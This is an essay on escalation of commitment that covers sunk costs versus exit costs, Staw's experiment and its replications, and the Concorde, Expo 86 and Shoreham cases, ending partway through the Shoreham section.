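# Escalation of Commitment in Real Projects: Concorde, Expo 86, Shoreham and Wars

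## What escalation of commitment is, and what happened with Concorde

Escalation of commitment means committing further resources to a course of action after evidence that it is failing. For example, a bank might lend more to a borrower who has stopped paying, or a government might fund another year of work on a machine that almost nobody wants to buy. Psychologists and management researchers have studied the pattern since the 1970s. Their standard cases are a few large public ventures: the Concorde airliner, the Expo 86 world's fair in Vancouver, the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, and wars whose defenders say that the dead must not have died in vain.

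The popular explanation is the sunk cost fallacy. A sunk cost is past spending that cannot be recovered, and the fallacy is treating it as a reason in itself to continue. Senator Jim Sasser gave a clear example in 1981, when he argued that terminating the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway so late would waste the funds already invested.

Other things can keep a failing project going. An exit cost is a future cost that arises only if somebody stops the project, such as a penalty, a write-off or a lost office. Institutional lock-in is persistence that contracts, laws, budgets, allies and organisational identity sustain, whatever any one decision maker believes. (In the stage model that Jerry Ross and Barry Staw later drew up, causes of this social and structural kind come in late, after the project's own economics and the psychology of its managers.)

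An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a firm has spent 90 on a project and needs to spend 30 more to finish it, and the finished project will be worth 20. Finishing loses another 10 and stopping loses nothing more, so the firm should stop. If a contract also makes the firm pay 15 for walking away, finishing still loses 10 but stopping now loses 15, so the firm should continue, even though the project is no better. In general, if V is the value of the finished project, C the remaining cost and E the exit cost, the firm should continue when V − C is greater than −E. The formula leaves out the 90 because that money is gone either way. An outsider who saw only the mounting losses could easily think the firm with the penalty clause was committing the fallacy.

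The drawbacks of cancelling a project also fall on particular people. If a minister would lose a seat by cancelling, that is a drawback for the minister, but one the taxpayer might gladly accept.

### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw ran the founding experiment on escalation of commitment in 1976. The Vietnam War was the background to his paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, but his subjects were 240 business students playing the finance chief of a company with falling earnings. In the first round, half the students chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get $10 million, while the rest read that someone else had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division either recovered or kept losing money. In the second round, each student split $20 million between the divisions.

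Students who had made the first choice and seen it go badly gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave it between $8 million and $10 million. Staw interpreted the gap as self-justification, in which people continue in order to show themselves or others that their first decision was right. The $10 million had already been spent in all four groups, so it cannot explain the gap. The result is therefore evidence about responsibility and does not prove the sunk cost fallacy, though people cite it as proof.

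It has also proved hard to reproduce. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario in Polish to 425 people and kept 365 after removing those who finished too fast or too slowly. Responsibility had no significant effect (p = 0.83), even when combined with bad results (p = 0.70), where escalation should appear. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing well. The study left out a step in which Staw's responsible students wrote down their reasons, which may have given those students more to justify. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw, and FORRT's entry on *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, in an atlas of replications, lists another attempt with mixed results. The effect probably exists under some conditions,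 but it is less reliable than its fame suggests, and Staw's experiment did not include outside pressures such as the threat of a lawsuit for stopping.

### Concorde, 1962 to 1976

The British government did face one. In *Concorde*, Owen (2002) pieced together the British side from Cabinet files and the recollections of ministers, officials and engineers who met at the Science Museum in London in 1998. In March 1959 a committee drawn from government research and the aircraft industry recommended that Britain build a supersonic airliner. Nick Gardner, who later prepared the ministry's cost estimates, recalled that the committee had no economist and estimated that development would cost £75–95 million and that the market would be 150 to 500 aircraft.

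Britain first looked for an American partner but did not find one. By November 1962, when the Cabinet had to decide on a joint project with France, the development estimate was £150–170 million. R. A. Butler's Cabinet committee reached no conclusion. Henry Brooke, for the Treasury, did not believe the aircraft was commercially viable and worried that neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, the state airline, would put in their own money. Sir Peter Baldwin, then in the Cabinet Secretariat, remembered Harold Macmillan settling the matter with the words "I am not going to allow De Gaulle to do it alone". Ministers therefore knew at the first decision that the commercial case was weak.

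The two governments signed their agreement, which had the status of an international treaty, on 29 November 1962. Its first article, reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty*, commits them to share the work, spending and sales proceeds equally. The agreement's scope had grown since July, when the draft covered only feasibility studies, with a Treasury limit of £50,000. By early November it covered the design of an aircraft, and by the end of the month it covered production too.

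The agreement contained no withdrawal clause. Christopher Benjamin, private secretary to successive aviation ministers, searched the records and found no explanation for the omission. When he challenged Peter Thorneycroft, who had done most of the negotiating, Thorneycroft replied that one could not start something so major with the French on the assumption that it would be stopped. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, had heard from colleagues that the omission was deliberate because the French usually backed out. If so, it ended up binding Britain instead. *The Road to Concorde* (2002) calls the agreement irreversible and traces it to Britain's weakness in 1961, when the Americans were unwilling to be partners and London was turning towards the Common Market.

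Doubts about Concorde reached the Prime Minister, Alec Douglas-Home, well before the change of government. A secret brief written for him in June 1964, now published by The National Archives, put the cost at £275 million or more (the online transcript prints "billion") and predicted that BOAC would receive "yet another unwelcome and uneconomic aircraft". On 25 June the Conservative Cabinet agreed that withdrawal was not politically practicable at that time and planned another review for later in the year, but the general election came first.

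Harold Wilson's Labour government took office that October with a large balance-of-payments deficit, and within ten days it announced an urgent re-examination of Concorde. It wanted to cancel the project, but George Thomson told the Commons that ministers had decided only to ask France for a review (Hansard, 1964). Roy Jenkins, the new Minister of Aviation, had learned of the plan the evening before the Cabinet approved it. He went to Paris to break the news, and over the following weeks the French gave the impression that they might sue for damages in The Hague. The government's law officers advised that Britain would lose and might have to pay some £200 million. Johnman and Lynch (2002), in *A treaty too far?*, describe a government that set out to cut a prestige project and then found that a treaty bound it much more strongly than a commercial contract would have. On 20 January 1965 Jenkins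 told the Commons that doubts remained but that Britain would stand by its treaty obligations.

For most of the next decade, ministers kept looking for a way out. Sir Philip Jones, who worked on the project in Whitehall from 1967 to 1973, said that the Cabinet examined it every three to six months and that "Ministers would have got out of it if they could". Lynch and Johnman write in *Technological Non-Co-operation* that Labour foresaw a commercial disaster and seriously considered withdrawing several times in the 1960s. Kossoff (1999), in *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde*, reported from released Cabinet papers that by 1968 Wilson and his ministers privately thought the aircraft an enormously expensive folly. The lawyers thought Britain could withdraw safely only by establishing jointly with France that circumstances had fundamentally changed since 1962. Tony Benn, the Minister of Technology,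 agreed terms for such a finding with his French counterpart in 1968.

In March 1969, a month before the first British test flight, the attorney general advised that a unilateral withdrawal had a fifty-fifty chance of bringing "unacceptable costs". *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019) describes both this advice and a memorandum of the same day from Benn, a Bristol MP, which reminded the Cabinet that 16,000 people were building Concorde, 8,000 of them in Bristol. The Cabinet put off the decision and slowed the funding.

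Meanwhile Concorde was losing its potential customers. By 1967 sixteen airlines held 74 options, but these only reserved places in the delivery queue, and Sir George Edwards of the British Aircraft Corporation called them phoney orders. The United States abandoned its own supersonic airliner in 1971, and in January 1973 Pan American and TWA gave up their options on Concorde, which left only the state airlines of the two countries building it.

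The estimated development cost, by contrast, rose from £150–170 million to £1,065 million by 1973, according to an account hosted by San José State University. By that account, inflation caused about a third of the rise, added development work another third, and errors in the first estimates a fifth. Without inflation, the estimate still rose more than fourfold. Gardner described how the added work arose. As the aircraft grew heavier, it needed a larger wheel, which no longer fitted inside the wing. The bulge that made room for the wheel increased drag, so the aircraft needed more fuel, which required a heavier structure and a still larger wheel. In 1967 Peter Champion, a planner at the British Aircraft Corporation, predicted much of the weight growth and cost by comparing Concorde with earlier projects. His managing director phoned him and told him to tear up the paper.

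Totals for Concorde's final cost vary with what they include. Gardner put development at £1.1 billion, *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* gives more than £1.3 billion, and one of Owen's participants counted more than £1.7 billion of public money. Owen puts British taxpayers' share at about £880 million.

Early in 1974 a joint committee of British and French officials concluded that the market had virtually vanished and the aircraft was commercially unviable. Edward Heath's Conservative government was ready to cancel the project if France agreed, but it lost office in March. Benn, back in charge of the project, published the officials' cost figures for five options, from immediate cancellation to a programme of 60 aircraft. In July Wilson and President Giscard d'Estaing agreed to complete sixteen aircraft and no more. Ken Binning, the official then running the British side,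 said the two leaders took fifteen minutes to agree. Passenger services began in January 1976, from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro.

David Henderson, who had been chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation in the 1960s, published a cost-benefit analysis the next year under the title *Two British Errors*. The errors were Concorde and the Advanced Gas-Cooled Reactor, a British design of nuclear power station. *When Missions Fail* (2023) restates his result as a combined loss of around £33 billion in 2023 prices. Henderson put part of the blame on state engineers who favoured the programmes and monopolised the advice that ministers heard. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* suggests that his article is the source of the Treasury's lasting fear of white elephants. His analysis covers the whole life of each programme, and it is a strong argument that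 Britain should never have begun them. Whether Britain should have stopped in 1965, 1969 or 1974 depends instead on the costs and returns still to come at each date.

### How Concorde became a fallacy

The biologists Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle had that distinction between past and future in mind when they borrowed the aircraft's name in 1976. Their paper, *Parental investment, mate desertion and a fallacy*, disputed an argument by Robert Trivers. Trivers had proposed that females are less likely than males to desert their young because they have already invested more in them, since an egg takes far more resources to produce than a sperm, and so have more to lose. Dawkins and Carlisle answered that a parent's past investment is gone, so natural selection should favour the parent that acts on what staying or leaving will yield from now on. They likened Trivers's reasoning to that of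 a government that finishes an airliner because it has already spent so much on it.

At that stage the mistake was one made by theorists, but later writers attributed it to animals. Coleman and Gross (1991) credit the phrase "commit the Concorde fallacy" to Weatherhead and to Dawkins and Brockmann, who used it for animals that seemed to defend past investment at the expense of future gain. Coleman and Gross noticed that nobody had defined the term, and proposed defining it as making decisions based on past investment rather than on expected future benefits.

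It is harder to show that an animal is committing the Concorde fallacy than the definition suggests. Sargent and Gross, in *Parental investment decision rules and the Concorde fallacy*, point out that if reproducing reduces a parent's ability to reproduce later, past investment and expected benefits are correlated. A parent that has worn itself out on one brood has poorer prospects of raising another, which makes the present brood worth more to it. It may therefore seem to be acting on past investment when it is responding sensibly to its future prospects. Engineering projects present a similar problem. In the worked example, the firm has only 30 left to pay because it has already spent 90, so heavy past spending often goes with a good reason to finish.

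### Did ministers reason from money already spent?

Jenkins explained in 1998 why he had accepted the reversal of 1965. He listed the size of the damages, the indignity of losing a case for breach of treaty, the harm to relations with Europe, and the taunts he expected whenever a later government said it was short of money after £200 million had been wasted on an illegal act. He did not list past spending. Little had been spent, since the project was under two years old when Labour tried to cancel it and the first prototype would not leave its hangar for another three years. These ministers had not chosen Concorde either, so they resembled the students in Staw's experiment who inherited someone else's decision and had nothing to justify.

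Britain faced a large and unusual exit cost. Denza, who had done the legal research on the damages, explained that Britain would have had to make good France's losses, so the French would have taken all the credit while the British paid half the bill. Under the formula, if Britain's share of the remaining work costs C, and a court would make Britain pay C even if it left, then continuing is better whenever the finished aircraft is worth anything to Britain. In 1969 the attorney general put the odds of Britain losing in court at fifty-fifty, which cuts the expected penalty to about half of C, so the aircraft would have to be worth at least the other half. This is a simplification, but it shows how a Cabinet could think Concorde a folly and still be right to pay for it.

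This explanation is weakest on whether France would really have sued. Jenkins later received unverifiable high-level hints that the third French note of January 1965 was France's final attempt and that it would then have given way. He believed Britain could have arranged "a quiet funeral" by approaching France confidentially at the start. Handel Davies, who knew the French officials well, had no doubt that they at least meant to go to court. If Jenkins was right, the exit cost was mostly bluff, and Britain's mistake was to misread its partner.

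The other reasons were also exit costs, some stronger than others. The jobs were real, but their loss would have fallen on Bristol and its MP, and the engineers could possibly have done other work. Jones recalled ministers asking whether to drop Concorde and join the European Airbus instead. The Common Market explains less of the 1965 reversal than people often suppose. It mattered to the Conservatives who signed in 1962, and again after 1970, when Heath's government made Concorde part of a European foreign policy. But Jenkins, the most pro-European of the Cabinet ministers who dealt with the project, thought it had no significant influence on the decisions of 1964–65.

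Prestige is harder to classify. Breaking a treaty damages a government's reputation in the next negotiation, which is a future loss, but finishing an aircraft because stopping would show that launching it was a mistake is self-justification. Baldwin summed up the motive of 1962 as "national honour", which covers both concern for reputation and self-justification.

Some of the evidence does support the fallacy as an explanation, or at least something close to it. The *Guardian* warned in 1969 that the more emotion and national pride went into Concorde, the harder it would be to judge the project impartially. Davies admitted that he and his fellow engineers may have let enthusiasm for their achievement cloud their judgement. The treatment of Champion's forecast looks like that of an organisation that did not want to know. In 1981 a Commons committee said that the project had "acquired a life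 of its own".

The decision of July 1974 is the strongest case for calling Concorde an escalation of commitment. By then officials of both countries had agreed that circumstances had changed, the finding the lawyers had wanted. Wilson, who had let the project continue in 1965, now had his own earlier decision to defend. Binning remembered the two leaders agreeing that the honour and the involvement of the parties ruled out cancellation. "Involvement" comes close to an appeal to what they had already put in.

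Even so, Binning said that officials still thought a claim for compensation highly probable, and Michael Meacher confirmed in Hansard (1974) that the treaty made no provision for one partner to carry on alone. The Treasury also left out the money already spent when it costed the choice. Joel Barnett's written answer in Hansard estimated how finishing the sixteen aircraft would directly affect the balance of payments from 1974 to 1986. It gave a loss of about £30 million in present value if no airline bought beyond the nine already on order, and a gain of about £10 million if all five remaining saleable aircraft found buyers, which they never did. This test was narrower than Henderson's because it covered only the balance of payments and not the full cost of finishing.

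## Expo 86: Ross and Staw's first field case, 1978 to 1986

Expo 86, a world's fair held in Vancouver from May to October 1986, was the first real project that Jerry Ross and Barry Staw studied as an escalation of commitment. The fair lost about $311 million (all sums for the fair are in Canadian dollars). In *Expo 86*, Ross and Staw (1986) reported that the projected loss grew from $6 million in 1978 to over $300 million in 1985, while the government of British Columbia held to its plans.

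Staw had made his name with experiments like the one on business students. By the 1980s he thought such experiments had reached their limit, as he told Chatman and Flynn in an interview for *Full-Cycle Micro-Organizational Behavior Research* (2005). A laboratory could hardly reproduce political pressure or a leader's sense of responsibility, and the stakes were too low.

### From a transport fair to Expo 86

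Accounts differ on who had the idea for Expo 86. The Canadian Encyclopedia credits Sam Bawlf, a provincial minister who in 1978 proposed an exposition for Vancouver's centenary. In Business in Vancouver's *The Expo effect*, another minister, Grace McCarthy, said that over lunch in London after the 1979 election she had asked Patrick Reid, president of the Paris bureau that awards world's fairs, for a fair. The province applied in June 1979 to hold "Transpo 86", a fair about transport, and the bureau approved it in November 1980. The first formal budget was $78 million and projected almost no deficit.

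Some people objected from the start. Mike Harcourt, then running for mayor of Vancouver, wrote to the bureau in 1980 asking it to turn the province down. He feared that the city would end up in debt, with no new transit system and no permanent housing on the site. He won the election and came to support the fair after the city had secured millions of dollars in improvements.

Peter Brown, a director of the fair, remembered interest rates reaching 20% and half the province's sawmills shutting during the recession of 1982. Premier William Bennett presented the fair as a way to revive the economy and defended it through two elections in which many voters did not share his priorities.

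Meanwhile, more foreign exhibitors signed up than the planners had expected, according to Bowen and Radzicki (1991) in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*. They also report that Mike Bartlett, a former theme park manager, taught the planners to think "big and first-class, not small and cheap". The planners added communications to the transport theme. In October 1983 the board's preliminary budget put spending at $802 million and the deficit at $311 million. Builders started on the first pavilion that same month, so the board knew roughly what the fair would lose before there was much construction to abandon. The public did not get the official figures until January 1985.

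Part of this loss was deliberate. The organisers kept admission cheap and sold season passes at a discount because they wanted people to come back, and the government started a lottery to cover the shortfall.

The best opportunity to stop came in April 1984, during a labour dispute that disrupted construction for five months. Jim Pattison, the businessman who chaired the Expo corporation, advised Bennett to cancel unless the building unions quickly accepted a settlement. In his autobiography, which Bowen and Radzicki quote, he put the write-off at about $80 million plus some lawsuits if they cancelled then, and about $950 million if they struggled on to the end of 1985. He admitted that cancelling would be "an international embarrassment" and would damage the province's investment prospects. Bennett did not cancel, and the builders finished on schedule.

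On the board's own forecast, a completed fair would lose $311 million. Stopping in April 1984 would have lost $80 million, or about $230 million less. Carrying on therefore made sense only if the lawsuits, the embarrassment and the wider benefits of holding the fair were together worth more than that. (Pattison's figure of $950 million seems to assume that the fair would collapse after most of the building was done, since a completed fair would at least have sold tickets.)

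By the summer of 1985 a headline in the Toronto *Globe and Mail* called Expo "as Costly to Kill as to Save". Bennett later gave Bowen and Radzicki a similar explanation, saying that once construction had begun and "very hard dollars" were going in, "your loss could be just as great by not proceeding". This can be sound arithmetic rather than the sunk cost fallacy. If the finished fair would lose $311 million overall, then abandoning it after spending more than $311 million would lose more, unless the government could sell what it had built. But Bennett placed the point of no return too early, at the decision to build. Six months after building began, the write-off was still only $80 million.

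### The stage model

Ross and Staw followed the case over time, using sources such as the budget summaries that newspapers had printed before the fair. They developed their stage model from the case, and it holds that the causes of persistence change as a project goes on.

Project causes come first. The fair was initially forecast to bring visibility and income for a small loss, so it was reasonable to begin. Psychological causes follow when the news turns bad. People who chose the project want to justify that choice, and they read ambiguous figures hopefully or dismiss bad ones as irrelevant. Ross and Staw saw this in Bennett, who argued harder for the fair as the forecasts worsened. Social causes, such as the wish to save face in public, begin at about the same time. Bennett had staked his career on the fair and might have lost office if he had withdrawn. Structural causes come last. By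 1985, on Ross and Staw's account, interest groups, the cost of stopping and broad goals for the region dominated the decision, whatever Bennett felt.

The order is plausible, but the Expo case cannot confirm it. Chatman and Flynn describe the case as a test of the model, whereas Ross and Staw present the model in their abstract as new theory that came out of the case. A theory will fit the events that suggested it. Ross and Staw later tested this one on the company that built Shoreham.

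The fourth stage also combines the cost of stopping, which is an exit cost, with goals for the region, which are benefits of going ahead. A government that pursues those goals is not necessarily trapped. Pattison's advice fits the second stage poorly too, because he was prepared to stop even though he had chaired the board since 1981 and had as much to justify as anyone except Bennett.

### What the fair cost, and who paid

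Ross and Staw wrote that a $78 million project had become a $1.5 billion one. The larger figure includes $698 million that foreign governments, companies and other participants spent on their own exhibits. The organisers' own budget grew from $78 million to $802 million, about tenfold rather than nineteenfold, and much of that growth paid for a bigger fair.

Ross and Staw's paper appeared in June 1986, a month after the fair opened, so they were judging it by forecasts. The fair drew about 22 million visits (20.1 million according to The Canadian Encyclopedia), against the 14 million organisers had expected. Bennett resigned in August, and his party won the October election comfortably.

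The final figures usually given are spending of $802 million, revenue of $491 million and a deficit of $311 million. They match the planners' projections exactly, even though the fair drew millions more people than expected, so they may come from the budget rather than the closing accounts. Two weeks after the fair ended, the *Los Angeles Times* article *Expo '86* (1986) estimated the cost at $1.2 billion and the deficit at only about $230 million. It also noted that the Expo corporation was 18 months late with one of its financial reports. Harcourt told NEWS 1130, in *'I was negative about the financial implications,' says Mike Harcourt* (2016), that the deficit was $600 million, including some $200 million that Ottawa had paid for a convention centre and cruise ship terminal.

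The federal government also contributed $25 million towards the deficit, and the lottery covered most of the rest. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the lottery money would otherwise have gone to public education. Bennett's government could therefore run a large deficit without making the cost obvious to taxpayers.

### Was it a mistake?

Michael Bowen, a management researcher at the University of Notre Dame, argued in 1987 that nobody had shown a decision error in cases like this. He reasoned that calling a project a failure in progress requires a credible standard that existed before the results came in, and large strategic decisions rarely have one. He also argued, in *Contrasting Perspectives on Rationality and the Analysis of Performance Outcomes*, that apparent errors may only reflect the analyst's assumptions.

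The following year, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988) applied this objection to Expo in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*. Bennett had told them that the fair was meant to attract international attention, promote tourism, encourage trade with Pacific Rim countries, and leave behind a developed site with better infrastructure. If so, the deficit was the price of those things, and critics who looked only at the fair's own income had missed its purpose.

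Radzicki and colleagues also built a computer simulation to show that a manager could complete a losing project without making an error. The manager first expects $750,000 in benefits and $500,000 in costs, then revises both forecasts as results arrive. In the model's three feedback loops, higher expected benefits encourage more spending, higher expected costs discourage it, and each completed task makes stopping more expensive. After month 17 of 48, the expected costs exceed the expected benefits, but the manager continues because completing the project still looks less costly than stopping.

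Their equations define the cost of stopping as the money spent so far, less the benefits received so far, plus any exit cost. Including past spending here is not the sunk cost fallacy, because the same spending is also part of the cost of completing and cancels out when the manager compares the two. Counting the 90 already spent, the firm in the earlier example ends up 100 down if it completes and 90 down if it stops, or 105 down if it stops under the penalty clause. It therefore reaches the same decisions as before.

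The exit cost in the simulation never exceeds $25,000, so the project continues mostly because of the manager's forecast of benefits. Halfway through, that forecast still gives a third of its weight to the original estimate. A manager who was too hopeful at the start, or who gives up the first estimate too slowly, can therefore follow the rule perfectly and still go on too long. The simulation shows that persisting through bad news can be rational, but it leaves open whether the forecasts are biased, and Ross and Staw had already located part of the bias there.

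Bennett made no real forecasts to examine. He told Bowen and Radzicki that he had never tried to work out what the benefits would be, and of the province's recovered confidence he said "You can't put a price on that". Bowen and Radzicki therefore regard the projected deficit as politically troublesome but irrelevant to people who believed that the total benefits would far exceed it. This defence would work equally well for a deficit of $600 million or $2 billion. Without the standard set in advance that Bowen demands, it is as hard to show that Bennett was right as that he was wrong.

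Still, Bennett had predicted before the fair that it would bring in tourists and make western Canada a centre of finance and trade, so he did not invent these aims afterwards to excuse the loss. In December 1983 consultants forecast that the larger fair would generate $2.8 billion of economic activity, a gross figure that is little guide to the net gain. Their tax forecasts are more useful. They expected an extra $172 million for the province and $400 million for Ottawa, so British Columbia would recover little more than half of the $311 million through its own taxes.

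Infrastructure is a better reason for starting the fair than for finishing it because, as Bowen and Radzicki themselves note, the roads, sewers, stadium and cleaned-up waterfront would have kept their value if the government had cancelled before opening day. The gains in tourism and trade did depend on holding the fair, but in October 1986 Harcourt said that most of the growth had been under way before anyone planned the fair. Unemployment in the province was 12.3% in August, at the height of the season.

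Later assessments are more favourable. In *A theoretical evaluation and empirical investigation into explanations for the escalation of commitment phenomenon*, a doctoral thesis on Expo 86 and Australia's Expo 88, Donohue (2006) reports that studies using social cost-benefit analysis found the Vancouver fair had achieved its aims for urban development. Donohue doubts that an accounting loss is the right test for such a project. For the fortieth anniversary, Fumano (2026) interviewed people who had been there for *Legacy of '86*. Harcourt now called the fair "90 per cent-plus good", and pointed to the SkyTrain transit line, the convention centre and the neighbourhood on the old fairground, where a developer has built more than 10,000 homes.

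Expo also displaced poor tenants, a harm that never appeared in its budget. Fumano cites estimates that between 500 and 1,000 of them lost their rooms in downtown hotels and boarding houses before the fair. One hotel evicted Olaf Solheim, an 88-year-old retired logger who had lived there for six decades. He died a few weeks later, and the city's chief medical health officer attributed his death directly to the move. Home prices in the region have since risen from about four times the median household income to 14 times by 2021. But even Jean Swanson, who picketed against the evictions, blames much of the city's homelessness on later federal cuts to social housing.

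The fair was probably worth much more than its ticket sales, and it is too strong to say that Bennett simply threw good money after bad. The decision of April 1984 is still the weak point in his defence. He had been advised to stop when the write-off would have been low, and he had no estimate of his own for judging when to stop.

### Isolating the effect of past spending

Even a perfect record of that decision would not show how much the money already spent had influenced Bennett. As spending on Expo rose, he became more publicly committed to the fair, more people came to depend on it, and the remaining cost of finishing it fell. Separating these causes would require similar projects that differed only in how much had already been spent.

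Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, found something close to this in American company takeovers. In some, the buyer agrees to pay with a fixed number of its own shares, and the deal takes about 105 days on average to complete. If the buyer promises a million shares worth $100 each, and a general rise in the stock market lifts them to $110 before completion, the takeover costs $110 million instead of $100 million, although the buyer has learned nothing new about the business. This avoids a problem with most comparisons, in which people who pay more for something usually wanted it more to begin with.

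Guenzel matched 279 such acquisitions that the buyers later sold or spun off with similar ones that buyers kept. The deals dated from 1980 to 2016. For each deal, Guenzel estimated how much market-wide movements, as opposed to news about the buyer, had changed the price, and then compared deals from the same year. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these chance changes raised the cost of the acquisition by about 1.3% of the buyer's market value and lowered the later divestment rate by 8–9%.

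Two checks support the result. Market movements did not predict later sales if they came after completion, when they could no longer alter the price, or if the deal fixed the price in dollars and let the number of shares vary. The effect also shrank by 30–50% once the chief executive who made the acquisition left, which fits Staw's original idea that people defend their own decisions. In *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions*, Guenzel suggested to Knowledge @ Wharton that companies might let someone else decide whether to sell.

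This is much better evidence for a sunk cost effect than anything in the Expo case, but the effect is modest. Financial distress in the acquired business's industry raised the rate of sale by nearly 50%, several times the sunk cost effect. Guenzel could not fully separate executives' own attachment to past costs from their fear of directors who share it, and lacked the data on sale prices and cash flows needed to work out what the delays cost. The executives in the study were also deciding whether to keep working businesses, acquired for a median price of $99 million, that other companies might buy. Bennett could finish or abandon his half-built fair, but could hardly have sold it.

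## Shoreham: a nuclear plant finished but never opened, 1965 to 1995

Ross and Staw then tested their stage model on a private company, which could not raise taxes or run a lottery to cover its losses. The Long Island Lighting Company, or LILCO, supplied electricity to Long Island, east of New York City. It spent $5.6 billion on a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, on the island's north shore, and never ran it commercially. Shareholders owned LILCO, but the state's Public Service Commission decided what it could charge customers, so LILCO could still hope to recover money it had already spent. This gave it a reason to continue that the government of British Columbia never had.

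### The estimates, 1965 to 1973

The New York State Comptroller's *Staff Study* (1996) gives LILCO's successive estimates.

| Year | Plan | Estimated cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Preliminary proposal | $65–75 million | Not given |
| 1967 | 540-megawatt reactor | $124 million | 1973 |
| 1969 | 820-megawatt reactor | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973 | 820-megawatt reactor | $560 million | 1977 |
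| Final cost | 820-megawatt reactor | $5.6 billion | Never opened |

The final cost was about 75 times the highest figure of 1965, but that figure was for a preliminary plan. It was about 26 times the estimate of 1969, the first for the reactor that LILCO actually built. (Some accounts, including Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, date the announcement to 1966.)

At the start, LILCO had good reasons to build Shoreham. Demand for electricity was growing, and nuclear power had few critics. Patrick Halpin, who later ran Suffolk County, where Shoreham stands, told News 12 that people thought of it as "the future".

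In *Long Island Lighting Co. v. Public Service Com'n of State of N.Y* (1987), the New York Supreme Court, Appellate Division, traced LILCO's difficulties to 1968, when the company's vice-president of engineering advised deferring the project because the regulatory and economic climates were unfavourable. This was the first recorded warning. The board authorised a larger reactor instead. LILCO's officials later gave economies of scale and growing demand as their reasons, although the estimated cost per kilowatt rose from about $230 to $265.

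Construction was still five years away, so past spending is unlikely to explain this decision, which looks more like overconfidence. Later work by the economist Robert Pindyck on investments of uncertain cost helps to show that the advice to wait was sound in principle. Using nuclear plants of the 1980s as an example, Pindyck distinguished uncertainty that a company can resolve only by building from uncertainty about conditions outside the project. A company may learn how hard a design is to build by starting construction, but it can learn what regulators will demand next year by waiting, without spending much.

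Regulation did change in the summer of 1971, when a federal court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, had to comply with a new environmental law. Two weeks later LILCO told Stone and Webster, the firm designing the plant, to stop work indefinitely. The engineering was 55% complete, short of the 80% LILCO had wanted to reach without interruption. Design work resumed in September 1972 with new and less experienced engineers, and LILCO received its construction permit in April 1973. By then the cost estimate had more than doubled in four years. Construction did not start until June, so this was probably LILCO's last chance to stop cheaply.

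### Mismanagement of the construction

In 1979 the Public Service Commission began a prudence review, an inquiry into which of a utility's costs were reasonable and can be charged to customers. The hearing produced over 11,600 pages of testimony and nearly 2,800 exhibits. In December 1985 four commissioners voted to disallow $1.395 billion, which LILCO's shareholders would have to absorb. The other three wanted to disallow at least $1.875 billion.

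The Appellate Division reviewed the evidence when LILCO appealed. LILCO had hired Stone and Webster at the urging of an executive vice-president whose son-in-law worked for the firm and was credited with winning the contract. The contract paid the firm's costs plus a fee, and LILCO broke its own policy by awarding it without the board's prior approval. LILCO enlarged the reactor by half but not the structure around it, so workers got in one another's way. It also drew up a faster schedule that needed two shifts, and kept it even though the unions refused to work the second.

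In 1976 a task force took over part of the reactor building, where careful scheduling and close supervision greatly sped up the piping work. LILCO disbanded it in December, and within a month progress was slower than before the task force began. A survey the next year found that workers spent 21% of their time on direct work, against an industry average of 31.5%.

Most of this was bad management rather than escalation of commitment. How well a company builds a plant is separate from whether it should build the plant at all. The commission was asking how much Shoreham should have cost, not whether LILCO should have stopped. Keeping the failed schedule comes closer to escalation, because LILCO could see that the schedule was not working.

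Mismanagement also accounts for only part of the cost. The disallowed amount was a quarter of the final $5.6 billion, and the dissenters' figure was a third. LILCO blamed most of the increase on changing federal safety rules. It also accused opponents of sabotaging the licensing hearings, for instance by reading newspaper articles aloud for days, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham*. Carrying costs, mainly interest on LILCO's borrowing, grew with every delay, whoever caused it, and came to $2 billion.

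### Suffolk County refuses to plan an evacuation

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and partly melted. In response, federal regulators required emergency plans for the area around each nuclear plant. They expected state and local governments to take part, which gave Suffolk County a way to block Shoreham.

The county had worked with LILCO for years, but in 1983 its legislature resolved that no local plan could protect residents in a serious accident, and it ended its emergency planning. Officials argued that the shape of Long Island made a safe evacuation impossible. Lou Howard was the only holdout among the 18 legislators. According to the South Shore Press' *Cautionary Tale of Long Island's Last Big Power Project*, Howard believed that a growing population needed a large power plant, and he did not want to waste the hundreds of millions already invested.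 His second reason is a clear example of the sunk cost fallacy, though it came from a politician rather than the company.

LILCO now had strong evidence that the plant might never open. But it finished major construction that year, so opening Shoreham would cost much less than building it had. The Environmental Defense Fund, which opposed Shoreham, proposed buying power from upstate New York and Canada and encouraging conservation. It estimated that these alternatives would cost about as much as the plant. By then, the case against Shoreham rested more on safety than on cost.

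The plant still had technical problems, including backup diesel generators that failed in tests in 1983. In May 1985 the county executive, Peter Cohalan, dropped his opposition and ordered the county to help with evacuation planning, but a judge ruled that he had no authority to do so.

### Why past spending still mattered to LILCO

LILCO had a stronger claim to recover Shoreham's costs from its customers if the plant operated than if it was abandoned. State law let a power company pass on the costs of a new plant if it had incurred them prudently, as The Christian Science Monitor explained in *$1.35 billion penalty sends jolt through nuclear-power industry*. The commission could also make customers pay for an abandoned plant, as it eventually did, but LILCO could not know how much they would pay, over how many years, or with what return to investors.

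In June 1985, Shoreham's expected final cost was $4.2–4.5 billion, and the commission had just announced that it would disallow $1.35 billion (slightly less than in its final order). That left about $3 billion that LILCO could hope to collect from customers if the plant opened. If, for example, LILCO expected to collect only half as much after abandoning the plant, abandonment would cost it about $1.5 billion.

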